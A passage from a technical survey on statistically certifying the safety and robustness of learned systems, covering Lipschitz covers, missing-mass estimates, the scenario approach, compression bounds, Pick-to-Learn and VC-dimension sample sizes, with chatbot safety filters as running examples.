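The supposition is also false. "Write a story without instructions for making a nerve agent" and "Write a story with instructions for making a nerve agent" differ by one word, and a model that complies with both gives a safe reply to the first and a dangerous reply to the second. In the Lipschitz argument, let the score be 1 for a safe reply and −1 for an unsafe one, and let distance be the number of tokens that differ. One substitution can change the score by 2, so L is 2. The margin η is at most 1, so a test covers a radius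 of at most half a token, which includes only the tested prompt.

The covering number is then the number of possible prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states without proof that a verifier that sees only a model's inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, make a number of queries on the order of the size of the input domain before it can declare every input safe. To see why, suppose a model is safe on all prompts except one, chosen at random. A verifier that has tried q of the 10^100 prompts has found the bad one with probability q/10^100, so it must try half of them for an even chance. Direct testing needs only a few thousand prompts because it is allowed to miss an unsafe prompt that almost nobody sends.

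One response is to measure distance between the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, where small changes are meaningful, and to train the model to have a low Lipschitz constant. Agarwal and colleagues give several reasons why this suits language models badly. The constraint applies to the vectors, not to the strings that users type. The bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, which makes it far too pessimistic. A low constant also prevents the model from concentrating its attention sharply on a few tokens, which many tasks require. Covering the space also takes more points, since 20 tokens of 4,000 numbers each make an 80,000-dimensional space. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 10^80,000 cells, nearly all of which correspond to no text.

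Agarwal and colleagues conclude that universal verification is practical only for sets of inputs with a compact symbolic description, such as all strings that fit a given pattern. They propose approximating the language model with a *weighted automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states whose properties are easier to prove. So far the construction applies only to a transformer with one layer. Building the automaton also starts with joining every pair of strings up to a chosen length and evaluating the model on each result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of two, this takes about 10²⁰ evaluations, and the number grows exponentially with the chosen length.

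### Errors that fit between the tests

Some serious errors are not smooth, and a cover can miss them even in two or three dimensions. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies programs that language models write to predict how a physical system behaves. A planner uses the program to search for the best actions. The developer accepts a program if it reproduces N randomly generated runs of the real system. In the simplest case, the system is a cart on a track with a wall, and the program is correct except that it leaves out the wall.

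If a random run touches the wall with probability r, all N runs miss it with probability (1−r)^N, as in direct testing. With the wall eight units from the centre of the track, about 1.1% of random runs touch it, so a test of 40 runs misses it 63% of the time. The largest reward lies beyond the wall, so a planner using the faulty program drove into the wall in every episode. It earned 0.02 on average, while the same planner with a correct program earned 17.77.

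Aguilar Martín proves that a smooth error cannot go undetected in this way. Suppose two models each have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and their predictions differ by η at some input. The difference between them changes at a rate of at most 2L, so it must exceed a smaller tolerance t throughout a ball of radius (η − t)/2L. A fine enough set of tests will include a point in that ball. When the cart hits the wall, however, its speed jumps to zero. No finite L allows such a jump, so the region where the two programs disagree can be as small as the rule makes it.

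The guaranteed volume is of order ((η − t)/L)ⁿ, where n is the total number of state variables and actions. For errors that are small relative to L, this volume shrinks exponentially as n grows, so in high dimensions a smooth error can be nearly as hard to find as a missing rule.

On the cart, Aguilar Martín's certificate rules out, with high confidence, any error as large as the wall's (4.2 units) between models with L up to 5.77. This excludes a smoothed version of the wall but not the real one. The covered region also contains only 1.9% of the points that the misled planner queries, because the planner steers toward places that random runs seldom reach.

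Even tests that hit the missing rule may not be enough to repair the program. Models of the GPT-5 family wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the runs included contacts with a wall or a similar stop on a pendulum, but in none of 156 attempts when the obstacle was a patch of sticky ground in two dimensions. A chatbot's safety filter that overlooks one language or text encoding resembles the program that lacks the wall rule, because it can be correct on every tested prompt and still fail throughout a small region with sharp edges.

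### Ways to need fewer points

An engineer can use fewer samples by spacing them widely where the margin is large. Mulagaleti and Del Prete do this for a *control barrier function*, a function h that is zero or below inside a region the system should never leave. Samples must be close together near the edge of the region, where a small error could carry the system out, but they can be sparse deep inside, where h is well below zero. The method divides the region into bands by the value of h and calculates a spacing for each band. In a two-dimensional example, 32 bands reduced the number of samples from 2.79 million to 274,000, and with other settings 11 bands reduced it from 2.06 million to 112,000.

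When the samples are random, using bands saves samples but lowers the overall confidence. If each band's certificate holds with probability 1−δ, Mulagaleti and Del Prete's guarantee for all q bands together has probability (1−δ)^q, which is only 19% for 32 bands at 95% each. Raising each band's confidence enough to bring the total back to 95% would roughly double the number of samples, which preserves most of the saving. The proof for random samples also has a gap. It assumes that a ball that is not entirely bad contains a good point of the same band, but if the band is thinner than the ball, the good point may belong to a different band or lie outside the region. Placing points deliberately in each band avoids this problem. Both versions still need a fine cover of the region's edge, and Mulagaleti and Del Prete acknowledge that their bound grows exponentially with dimension.

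A cover may also need fewer points if real inputs use only a few of the available dimensions. A language model may represent each token by 4,096 numbers, while the resulting points may lie close to a curved surface on which far fewer coordinates specify a position. The number of those coordinates is the *intrinsic dimension*, m. Covering the surface would take about 10ᵐ points instead of 10ⁿ.

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured intrinsic dimension in four open models, mostly on 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens. Their main method compares the distances from a point to its second and fourth nearest neighbours. The ratio of those distances gets closer to 1 as the points fill more dimensions. The method assumes points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. In all four models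 the intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling a passage's tokens raised the peak.

These results do not give the m that a certificate needs. Each measurement gives the dimension of the tokens of a single passage inside the model, but a cover of the input space needs the dimension of the set of all prompts. Shuffling text can affect these two dimensions in opposite ways. Viswanathan and colleagues found a higher dimension for shuffled text, but they note that studies with one point per prompt found a lower one.

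Even with the right measurement, the engineer would have to assume that every prompt the system might receive lies on the surface, and that safety changes smoothly along it. The first assumption is doubtful for attacks. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the intrinsic dimension at each layer, and it separated malicious prompts from benign ones with 90 to 95% accuracy. The two kinds of prompt evidently differ in geometry, so a cover built from ordinary prompts might not come near the malicious ones. Even if both assumptions held, an m of 20 would require 10²⁰ points.

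Lyu tried the substitution on a data set of Californian house prices with an estimated intrinsic dimension of about six. The coverage formula gave a requirement of 7,494 samples to keep the average prediction error below 0.5. A model trained on that many samples had an error of 0.38, but a model trained on 749 also met the target, with an error of 0.44. The experiment therefore does not show that the formula gives the number of samples needed, and a low average error is a much weaker goal than safety at every point.

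The last escape is to cover most of the probability instead of all of the space. Sort the possible inputs into cells, and let the *missing mass* be the probability that a new input falls into a cell that no test has reached. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple estimate for it:

missing mass ≈ f₁/N,

where f₁ is the number of cells that contain exactly one of the N samples. To see why, remove one sample and treat it as new. It falls into an otherwise empty cell exactly when it was the only one there, and this happens for f₁ of the N samples. If 3,000 of 10,000 prompts are alone in their cells, about 30% of future prompts will fall into cells without a test. The dimension n does not appear, and cells that P almost never reaches cost nothing.

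Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to cells with too few samples in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all cells with fewer than τ samples, so τ = 1 gives the missing mass. With τ = 5, they report about 95% both for data from wrist-worn motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. The small hospital sample makes this agreement less striking, since 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes leave few codes with five or more cases. According to the method section, the figures come from observed frequencies, not the Good–Turing formula. Observed frequencies give a cell without samples a probability of zero, so the calculation tends to understate the blind-spot mass and would always give zero for τ = 1.

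The blind-spot mass depends heavily on the choice of cells. In their experiments on a public data set of physical activities, it rose when they split the original 14 activities into 44 cells by the tilt of the sensor, and rose again when they split those into 78 by intensity of movement. The choice is harder with prompts. If every distinct string is its own cell, almost every long prompt appears only once and f₁/N is close to 1. If the cells are broad topics such as "chemistry homework", a few thousand prompts may reach nearly all of them, but one safe reply about chemistry does not show that the rest of the topic is safe. A certificate of this kind has to assume that all inputs in a cell are safe if the tested ones are, and that assumption becomes less plausible as the cells get larger.

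The formula f₁/N also gives only an estimate. To get a bound with confidence 1−δ, the tester can fix the list of covered cells, draw a fresh sample, count the inputs that fall outside the list, and apply the Clopper-Pearson method to that count. But the same sample would bound the violation probability directly, at about 3/N if every reply is safe, without any assumption about cells. Covering the probability mass therefore has no advantage over direct testing for prompts drawn from P.

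The advantage of a certificate that covers the input space is that the operator knows which inputs the tests cover and can make the system refuse all others. If the assumption about cells holds, the system is safe on every input, including those an attacker chooses. The missing mass is then the share of ordinary requests that the system refuses, which would be about 30% in the example with 10,000 prompts.

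## What does the scenario approach count instead of input dimensions?

In the scenario approach, the sample size depends on d, the number of variables the engineer adjusts, not on the input dimension n. The approach tolerates a violation probability ε, as direct testing does, so it doesn't need a tested point near every input. Unlike direct testing, it lets the engineer use the same samples to choose a decision and certify it. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi laid its foundations in control theory around 2005.

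In a *convex scenario program*, the engineer draws N samples z₁, …, z_N from P and solves

minimise c·x over x in ℝᵈ, subject to g(x, zᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here x is the decision, c·x is the objective to be minimized, and g(x, z) ≤ 0 means that the decision meets the specification on sample z. Each constraint has to be convex in x, so if two decisions satisfy it, every decision on the line between them does too. The constraint can depend on z in any way, and z can be a single number or a photograph. V is now the chance that a new sample breaks the constraint.

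For example, suppose a company's chatbot filter assigns each reply a risk score and blocks replies that score t or more. The company wants to block as little as possible, so it picks the highest t that still blocks every unsafe reply in its sample. This is a scenario program with one variable, t. The unsafe reply with the lowest score determines t, and the company could delete every other reply from the sample without changing the result.

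### Why d samples are enough to fix the decision

A *support constraint* is a sample whose removal would change the optimal decision. With two variables and straight-line constraints, the best point is normally at a corner where two lines cross, and both lines are support constraints. A convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints.

The reason is Helly's theorem. If finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d+1 of them have no point in common. Here the sets are the N regions of decisions that the samples allow, plus the region of decisions better than the optimum. No decision lies in all of these sets, because a decision allowed by every sample cannot be better than the optimum. So some d+1 of the sets have no common point. The region of better decisions must be one of them, since the optimum lies in all the other sets. The remaining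 d samples therefore rule out every better decision on their own. If no two decisions tie for best, deleting any other sample leaves the optimum unchanged.

These d samples also form a *compression set*, a subset from which the algorithm produces the same decision as from all N. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1986 how to turn a small compression set into a guarantee. Pick any d samples and compute a decision from them alone. The other N−d samples had no influence on it, so they serve as a fresh test. If the decision has V above ε, it passes that test with probability at most (1−ε)^(N−d). There are C(N, d) ways to pick the d samples, and adding up the risks gives

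Pr[V > ε] ≤ C(N, d) · (1−ε)^(N−d).

This overcounts, because the events for different subsets can overlap. Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros (2014), in *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization*, work out the case in which exactly one subset of size d reproduces the decision. By symmetry, each subset is then the right one with probability 1/C(N, d), whatever N is. This is possible only if the decision computed from d samples has a violation probability of at most α with probability αᵈ. Integrating over α gives the exact result

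Pr[V > ε] = Σ (i = 0 to d−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)^(N−i).

For convex programs with fewer support constraints, the right-hand side is an upper bound under mild conditions.

The sum is the Clopper-Pearson formula with d−1 failures, so adjusting d variables requires as many samples as allowing d−1 failures in a direct test. At 95% confidence and an ε of 0.001, the company needs 2,995 samples to choose and certify its filter threshold, the same number it needs to test a fixed system. Adjusting two variables requires 4,742 samples, and adjusting eleven requires about 17,000.

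### From ten variables to a billion

A standard estimate of binomial tails, the Chernoff bound, gives a sufficient sample size that is easier to use:

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + d).

With ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this is 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,800 samples. Solving the binomial formula directly reduces this to about 3,300. Here too, reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² adds only about 2,800 samples to the simpler formula's result.

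If the decision is the weights of a language model, with d = 10⁹, the formula gives 200 billion independent samples. Using the exact sum instead doesn't help much, since it is still about a half when N is 100 billion. With fewer than a billion samples, the sum equals 1 and the bound is vacuous. The scenario approach avoids a sample count that grows exponentially with the input dimension, but its count still grows in proportion to d. Training a neural network also isn't a convex program, so this argument would not justify the certificate even with 200 billion samples.

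A different measure of complexity can remove d from the formula. Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, requires the decision to satisfy each sampled constraint with room to spare, g(x, zᵢ) ≤ −γ for some margin γ. If it does so on every sample, then with confidence 1−δ

V ≤ (2/γ) · R + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

R is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the available constraint functions can match random plus and minus signs attached to the samples. The bound holds for every decision in the allowed domain at once, so it requires neither convexity nor an optimiser that finds the true optimum.

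If the constraints are linear in x, and x and the vector of coefficients each have length at most 1, then R is at most 1/√N for any number of variables. With a margin of 0.1 and the same ε and δ as before, this bound requires about 5.1 million samples. That is a thousand times what the ordinary formula requires for ten variables, but less than it requires once d exceeds about 25,000. The bound depends on the lengths staying bounded. If x can be ten times as long with the same margin, the number of samples rises almost a hundredfold, and the weights of a large network form a very long vector. Lauer's results for specific problems cover polynomial constraints and combinations of them, but a deep network's output depends on its weights in a far more complicated way.

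### Bounding a network's outputs under random noise

The variables can be something other than the network's weights, such as limits on its outputs. Suppose an engineer has a trained image classifier that gives ten scores, one for each label, and wants to know how far random camera noise can move them. The engineer adds noise from a chosen distribution to one image, runs the classifier, and repeats this N times with fresh noise. A scenario program then finds the smallest box that contains all the outputs. The box has a lower and an upper limit for each score, so d is 20. With an ε of 0.01 and a δ of 10⁻⁶, about 6,800 runs are enough to guarantee that at most 1% of noisy copies produce scores outside the box. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the image, which may have 150,000 numbers, or of the classifier, which may have a billion weights.

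If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the box, the noise changes the label at most 1% of the time. An engineer who cares only about the label can use a single variable, the correct label's smallest lead over any other label in the sample. This takes 1,375 runs, the same as testing directly whether the label changes. The box is worth the extra runs when the specification isn't settled, because the engineer can compare it with any safe region later without drawing new samples.

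Control engineers face the same problem in reachability analysis, when they predict where a vehicle or robot will end up under random disturbances. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) includes reachability analysis as one of four applications. In the image example, the certificate covers one image and one noise distribution, not disturbances that an attacker chooses.

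### Counting after the data are seen

A program with a thousand variables may turn out to have ten support constraints. The binomial formula can't use this smaller number, because the engineer has to fix d before drawing any data. In the *wait-and-judge* approach, the engineer solves the program first, counts the size k of the compression set, and reads the bound on V from a curve that depends on k, N and δ. This approach can also be used for non-convex problems, where there may be no useful limit on k in advance.

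Early versions required the program to be *non-degenerate*, which roughly means that its smallest compression set is unique. Real data often violate this condition. If two samples are identical and the decision depends on keeping one of them, deleting either one leaves the decision unchanged, so neither is a support constraint. An engineer who doesn't know P can't check the condition.

Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, removes it for problems where the compression set never exceeds d. The decision has to satisfy all samples, it must not depend on their order, and adding a sample that it already satisfies must leave it unchanged. The proof splits the N samples into two groups. A given set of d samples is the compression set of the first m with probability 1/C(m, d), and a decision with V above ε satisfies the other N−m with probability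 at most (1−ε)^(N−m). Summing over all sets of d gives

Pr[V > ε] ≤ [C(N, d) / C(m, d)] · (1−ε)^(N−m)

for whichever m makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting m = d recovers Littlestone and Warmuth's bound. With 500 samples, a d of 10 and 95% confidence, their formula gives an ε of 9.7% and Berger's gives 3.9%. The binomial formula gives 3.1%, so doing without the extra assumption costs fairly little.

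Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, drop both non-degeneracy and the advance limit on k. They require only that the procedure for picking the compression set has the *preference* property, which means that if it picks the set T from the full data, it must pick T again after any of the samples outside T are deleted. Under this condition, they bound the probability φ that one new sample would change the compression set. If every new sample that violates the decision also changes the set, V is at most φ. If some of the old samples still violate the decision, the engineer adds them to the count, so a compression set of 8 and 3 further violations give k = 11.

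For k below N, the bound εₖ is the solution of

C(N, k) = (δ/N) · Σ (m = k to N−1) C(m, k) · (1−εₖ)^(−(N−m)).

Before solving a convex program with 1,000 variables, 10,000 samples and a δ of 10⁻⁶, an engineer can guarantee only that V is at most about 11.5%. If the solution has a compression set of ten members, the guarantee improves to 0.39%. Knowing in advance that k could not exceed ten would have given 0.33%, so counting afterwards loosens the bound by only about 0.06 percentage points.

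Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) give a short proof of this formula in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*. Let p(k, m) be the probability that, given m samples, the procedure picks exactly the first k and the φ of those k exceeds εₖ.

- Every group of k samples is equally likely to be the one picked. The sum of C(m, k) · p(k, m) over all k is therefore the probability of a single event, and it is at most 1.
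- If the procedure still picks the first k after another sample arrives, then by preference it picked them before, and the new sample caused no change. When φ exceeds εₖ, that has a probability below 1−εₖ, so p(k, m+1) ≤ (1−εₖ) · p(k, m).

Multiplying the equation for εₖ by p(k, N) and applying the second step repeatedly gives C(N, k) · p(k, N) ≤ (δ/N) · Σ C(m, k) · p(k, m), with m running from k to N−1. Summing over k and using the first step for each of the N values of m then shows that the total probability of a false certificate is at most (δ/N) · N = δ.

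### How good these bounds can get

Paccagnan and Tirlea also prove that this bound can't be improved by assuming preference alone. They construct a procedure that sorts N random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the smallest ones for as long as each falls below a threshold set just above the curve εₖ. Whenever the procedure stops before keeping all N, the true probability of change is slightly higher than the certified one. The thresholds can be chosen so that this happens with probability arbitrarily close to δ.

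No curve can therefore lie below this one for every k and keep the same confidence, but a curve could still be lower for some k and higher for others. Garatti and Campi (2026), in *Learning by Compression*, use this freedom to show that

V ≤ k/N + max(1, 2·ln(1/δ)) / √N

with confidence 1−δ. On the older curve, the margin above k/N shrinks in the worst case like √(ln N / N). Without the logarithm, it shrinks at the same rate as when a tester estimates the failure rate of a fixed system. This is a result about very large samples. In the example with 10,000 samples and a k of ten, the curve behind the new bound gives 13% where the old one gives 0.39%, and Garatti and Campi say themselves that the older choice is usually better at moderate N.

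They also prove that the term k/N is unavoidable at any confidence above 50%, and their examples show how input dimension can still matter through its effect on k. Suppose a system accepts an input only if it lies inside the convex hull of the samples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The corners of the hull form the compression set. If the samples lie on a circle, every sample is a corner, so k = N, and the system rejects practically every new sample even though it accepts all the samples used to build it.

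If the samples fill an n-dimensional ball evenly, k grows in proportion to N^((n−1)/(n+1)), so k/N falls only as N^(−2/(n+1)). With 99 dimensions, reducing k/N tenfold takes 10⁵⁰ times as many samples. The formula for εₖ does not contain n, but n still affects εₖ through k when the decision traces the shape of a high-dimensional sample.

Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, study which scenario algorithms can have a guarantee at all. They call an algorithm learnable if, for every ε and δ, some number of samples is enough whatever the input distribution. Two conditions were already known to be sufficient: a compression set of bounded size, and a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class of yes/no rules can label in every possible way). Neither is necessary. For example, the scenario approach easily handles a convex program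 with two variables and an infinite VC dimension.

In another counterexample, each sample forbids one whole number, and the algorithm returns one more than the sum of all the forbidden numbers. No small subset of the samples is enough to reconstruct that sum, so there is no bounded compression. The algorithm is still learnable, because each decision violates only one constraint. Berger and Jungers also define a variant of the VC dimension that must be finite for an algorithm to be learnable, but a finite value doesn't guarantee learnability. A complete characterisation of learnability is still missing. The practical lesson for engineers is to try both compression and VC dimension before concluding that an algorithm can't be certified.

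### Pick-to-Learn

Ordinary neural network training has no useful compression set, since every sample affects the weights a little. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, get around this by wrapping the training method in an outer loop. The engineer supplies an initial model, a training method and a score for how badly the model does on a sample. The loop then runs as follows:

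1. Start with the initial model and an empty training set T.
2. Run the current model on every sample outside T. If it meets the specification on all of them, stop.
3. Otherwise, move the sample with the worst score into T.
4. Train the model on T and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, k is the number of samples in T, and the engineer reads the bound from a curve like the one above. The preference property holds because a sample that stays outside T was never the worst at any step, so deleting it would leave every step unchanged. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. A large network can have a small k if training on a few hard examples is enough for it to handle the rest.

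They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with a network of about 1.2 million weights, using only 1,000 images at a time. They compared the method with two alternatives. The test-set method trains on some images and tests on the others. A PAC-Bayes bound gets looser the further the model moves from a prior fixed before seeing the data. The table gives averages over 60 sets of images at 96.5% confidence.

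| Method | Certified error | Error on 10,000 new images | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 min 1 s |
| Test set | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 min 1 s |

Pick-to-Learn produced the most accurate model, but the plain test set gave the better certificate in a fraction of the time. The figures for Pick-to-Learn also depend on a good initial model. Training that model used half of the 1,000 images, and only the other half counted towards the bound.

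On a curve-fitting problem with 200 samples, Pick-to-Learn gave a certified error of 17.2%, compared with 25.0% using a test set. A prediction counted as an error if it missed the true value by more than 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap may be because Pick-to-Learn's outer loop targets this criterion, while standard training doesn't.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, obtained much tighter certificates with more data and easier tasks. They trained small image networks to tell two digits apart, such as 4 from 9, on training sets of roughly 10,000 images. The loop stopped after using 0.7 to 2.2% of the images. The certified error was 0.86 to 2.53% at 99% confidence, and the error on new images was 0.25 to 0.77%. Ordinary training on all the images gave a slightly lower error on new images, 0.16 to 0.44%.

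They also applied the loop to DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The model classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. After preliminary training on half of the training data, the loop ran on the other half, about 144,000 reviews, and added 32 at a time. It used about 1,140 reviews over around 36 rounds of training. The model still misclassified 4.7% of the training reviews when training stopped, so the original Pick-to-Learn bound did not apply. Their own bound certified an error of at most 13.9%, and the error on new reviews was 5.6%.

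An extension by Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues covers such cases by adding the remaining violations to k. On the reported averages, k would be about 8,000 and the certified error roughly 6%, before allowing for adding reviews in batches or choosing among several training settings. But Bazinet and colleagues also had 400,000 reviews that were not used in training. Testing the model directly on these certifies an error of about 5.7%, without a special training loop or compression theory. Pick-to-Learn is worth using when samples are so scarce that setting some aside for testing would noticeably harm the model.

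The DistilBERT certificate covers how often a classifier mislabels a review, which is far from certifying the safety of generated text. In principle, a company could run the same loop on a chatbot by drawing prompts from P, having a judge score the replies, fine-tuning on the worst one, and repeating until every remaining reply is safe. In each round, the chatbot would have to answer every remaining prompt again, and the judge would have to score every new reply. A large k would also increase the number of prompts needed. If fine-tuning a chatbot took as many examples as DistilBERT did, certifying an ε of 0.001 at 99% confidence would take about 1.3 million prompts, with no unsafe reply left among those outside T. If the company instead froze the finished chatbot and tested it on fresh prompts, about 4,600 would be enough.

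## When does VC dimension give a usable sample size?

Pick-to-Learn can certify only a decision that its own training loop produced. A bound based on *uniform convergence* holds simultaneously for every decision in a class, provided the company fixed the class before drawing the samples. The company can then choose among those decisions by using any optimiser, trying a hundred settings or picking a favourite by eye.

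The simplest class is a finite list. Suppose the company writes down M candidate filters for its chatbot before it draws the prompts. The Bonferroni correction, which replaces δ with δ/M in the rule for direct testing, then gives

N = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million candidates, an ε of 0.001 and 95% confidence, this is about 16,800 prompts, less than six times the number for a single filter.

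A filter with an adjustable threshold belongs to an infinite class, so the formula gives no finite N. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem in 1971 by counting the different results a class can produce on the sample, instead of the rules in the class. If N replies have different risk scores, the threshold must cross one of those scores to change which replies the filter blocks. The infinitely many thresholds therefore produce only N+1 different results.

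### From labellings to a sample size

The *VC dimension* of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for rules that label points on a line "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. These rules can label two points in all four ways, but with three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3. *Revisiting Random Points* (2022) lists the general values in n dimensions, which are n+1 for flat boundaries and 2n for boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Convex regions have an infinite VC dimension because a convex region can pick out any subset of points on a circle.

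Once N exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings grows only as a power of N. Intervals can label ten points in 56 ways out of 1,024. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, turn this into a sample size, with explicit constants, by imagining a second sample:

- Suppose some rule in the class has V of at least ε but no violations among the N samples. In a second sample of N, it would have at least εN/2 violations, except with probability e^(−εN/8).
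- Now pool the two samples and split them again at random. For any one labelling with that many violations, the chance that all of them land in the second half is at most 2^(−εN/2).
- The class can label the 2N points in at most about (2N)^VC ways, where VC is its VC dimension.

Adding up the risks gives

Pr[some rule with V ≥ ε has no violations] ≤ (2N)^VC · 2^(−εN/2) / (1 − e^(−εN/8)).

The N that brings this down to δ is of order (VC·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. Input dimension matters only if it affects the VC dimension.

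The constants in the inequality are fairly large. For the chatbot filter with one threshold, which has a VC dimension of 1, the inequality requires about 41,300 samples at an ε of 0.001 and 95% confidence, while the scenario approach required 2,995. The dependence on VC dimension is unavoidable, though. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) gives a matching lower limit of (VC−1)/(32ε) samples, below which every learning method fails on some combination of distribution and correct rule.

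All this assumes that the chosen rule has no violations on the sample. If it has any, the company has to estimate a failure rate instead of checking that none occurred. The sample size then grows as 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted gap between the observed and true rates, for the same reason as with Hoeffding's inequality in direct testing. With a VC dimension of 2, an ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the zero-error formula requires about 6,300 samples, while the formula in *Revisiting Random Points* for estimating every rule's failure rate to within ε requires about 4.3 million.

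### Neural networks

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, settled how VC dimension grows for networks built from piecewise-linear units. The most common unit of this kind, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For W weights in D layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between

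c · W·D·log(W/D) and C · W·D·log W,

where c and C are constants.

A network can therefore have a VC dimension far above its number of weights. The proof of the lower bound relies on weights being real numbers with unlimited digits. One weight can store a long list of labels in its binary digits, and later layers extract them a few at a time. More layers can extract more digits, which is why depth multiplies the bound.

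With the constants set to 1, a model with 10 billion weights and 40 layers has a VC dimension of about 13 trillion, and certifying an ε of 0.01 takes about 6×10¹⁵ prompts. Collecting them at ten million prompts a day would take 1.7 million years.

The bound is vacuous for any realistic number of prompts, and a tighter derivation would not fix it. A VC dimension of 13 trillion means there are 13 trillion inputs on which the weights can produce every possible pattern of right and wrong answers. Suppose P is uniform over those inputs and the company tests a trillion of them. Some setting of the weights passes all of these tests and fails on every other input. Its violation probability is at least 92%, and a guarantee for all settings of the weights has to cover it.

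Training is very unlikely to reach such a setting. Skalse notes that networks generalise well from far less data than the bound requires, and that adding weights usually improves them even though it makes the bound worse. He suggests assuming a prior probability distribution over the functions to be learned, since many functions that a network could express never come up in practice. PAC-Bayes bounds also use a prior, but it doesn't have to describe the world accurately.

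Real weights have limited precision, which helps a little. If each of the 10 billion weights takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^(160 billion) different models, and the formula for a finite list applies. Reaching an ε of 0.01 then requires about 11 trillion prompts, or 3,000 years' worth. With a billion prompts, the bound on V is still practically 100%.

Language models are transformers, which also contain attention layers that select information from earlier positions in the text. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that for an input of T tokens the VC dimension is at most of order W·D·log(TW), with a nearly matching lower bound. In the 10-billion-weight example, lengthening the prompt from a thousand tokens to a million raises this bound by only 23%. The dependence on T is logarithmic because an attention layer makes discrete choices among T positions,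 and each choice can encode only about log₂ T labels.

The result extends to models that write out T′ tokens of reasoning before an answer. Yang and colleagues show that when the training examples include the full reasoning, a learner that matches every token needs on the order of W·D·log((T+T′)W)/ε examples, up to a factor of ln(1/ε). No other method can do substantially better in the worst case. Because T′ appears only inside the logarithm, long replies add little to the requirement, which depends mostly on the weights.

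Their proof assumes "hard" attention, where each position attends only to the best match. Commercial models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. The best upper bound Yang and colleagues know for softmax attention grows as a power of T. The count of 16-bit models doesn't depend on the type of attention.

### Small classes on large inputs

VC dimension is much more useful when the company freezes the chatbot and uses the data only to choose a simple rule about its behaviour. Suppose the filter gives each reply a risk score and the judge gives it a severity score. A violation is a reply that the filter lets through because its risk score is below t, but whose severity is at least s. The company wants to choose t and s after looking at the results.

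Each pair of thresholds defines a corner-shaped region in the plane of the two scores, and these regions have a VC dimension of 2. Among any three replies, a region that contains the one with the highest risk score and the one with the lowest severity also contains the third, so the regions can't pick out every possible subset of the three. With an ε of 0.001 and 95% confidence, about 77,600 prompts are enough. The company can then pick any t and s for which the sample contains no violation, and the certificate holds regardless of prompt length or model size.

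More elaborate rules can also have a low VC dimension. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) uses a general result by Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum. A rule with p adjustable numbers, made up of q polynomial inequalities of degree at most r, has a VC dimension of at most 2p·log₂(8e·r·q), whatever the input dimension. The formula is convenient but loose, giving 22 for the two-threshold regions. Blohm also applies the approach to rules about how a machine's signals change over time, with settings learned from the recorded data.

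### Certifying robustness across all inputs

Blohm and colleagues use two-threshold regions to certify image classifiers against small changes to the image. A classifier is robust at an image, up to distance ρ, if its label stays the same whenever every pixel value changes by less than ρ. No useful classifier is robust everywhere, because some images lie next to the boundary between two labels. They therefore require robustness only on images where the classifier's score, the probability it assigns to its chosen label, is at least κ.

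The method has four steps:

1. Draw N images from P.
2. For each image, record the classifier's score and run a local check that measures the distance to the nearest image with a different label.
3. Plot each image as a point with these two numbers as coordinates.
4. For any ρ and κ, look for counterexamples, meaning points with a score of at least κ and a distance below ρ.

With high confidence, the sample is an *ε-net*: it contains at least one point from every region in the family with probability at least ε. So any region in the family without a sampled point has probability below ε. David Haussler and Emo Welzl introduced ε-nets in the 1980s. An ε-net only has to contain points from the regions that matter to the specification, whereas a cover of the input space needs a tested point near every input. Here the regions that matter lie in a plane, even if each image has 150,000 numbers.

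Blohm describes an earlier version of the method that used balls in the input space as its regions. An empty ball is hard to interpret, because it shows only that few images fall inside it. Balls in n dimensions also have a VC dimension of n+1, so the sample size would again depend on the input dimension.

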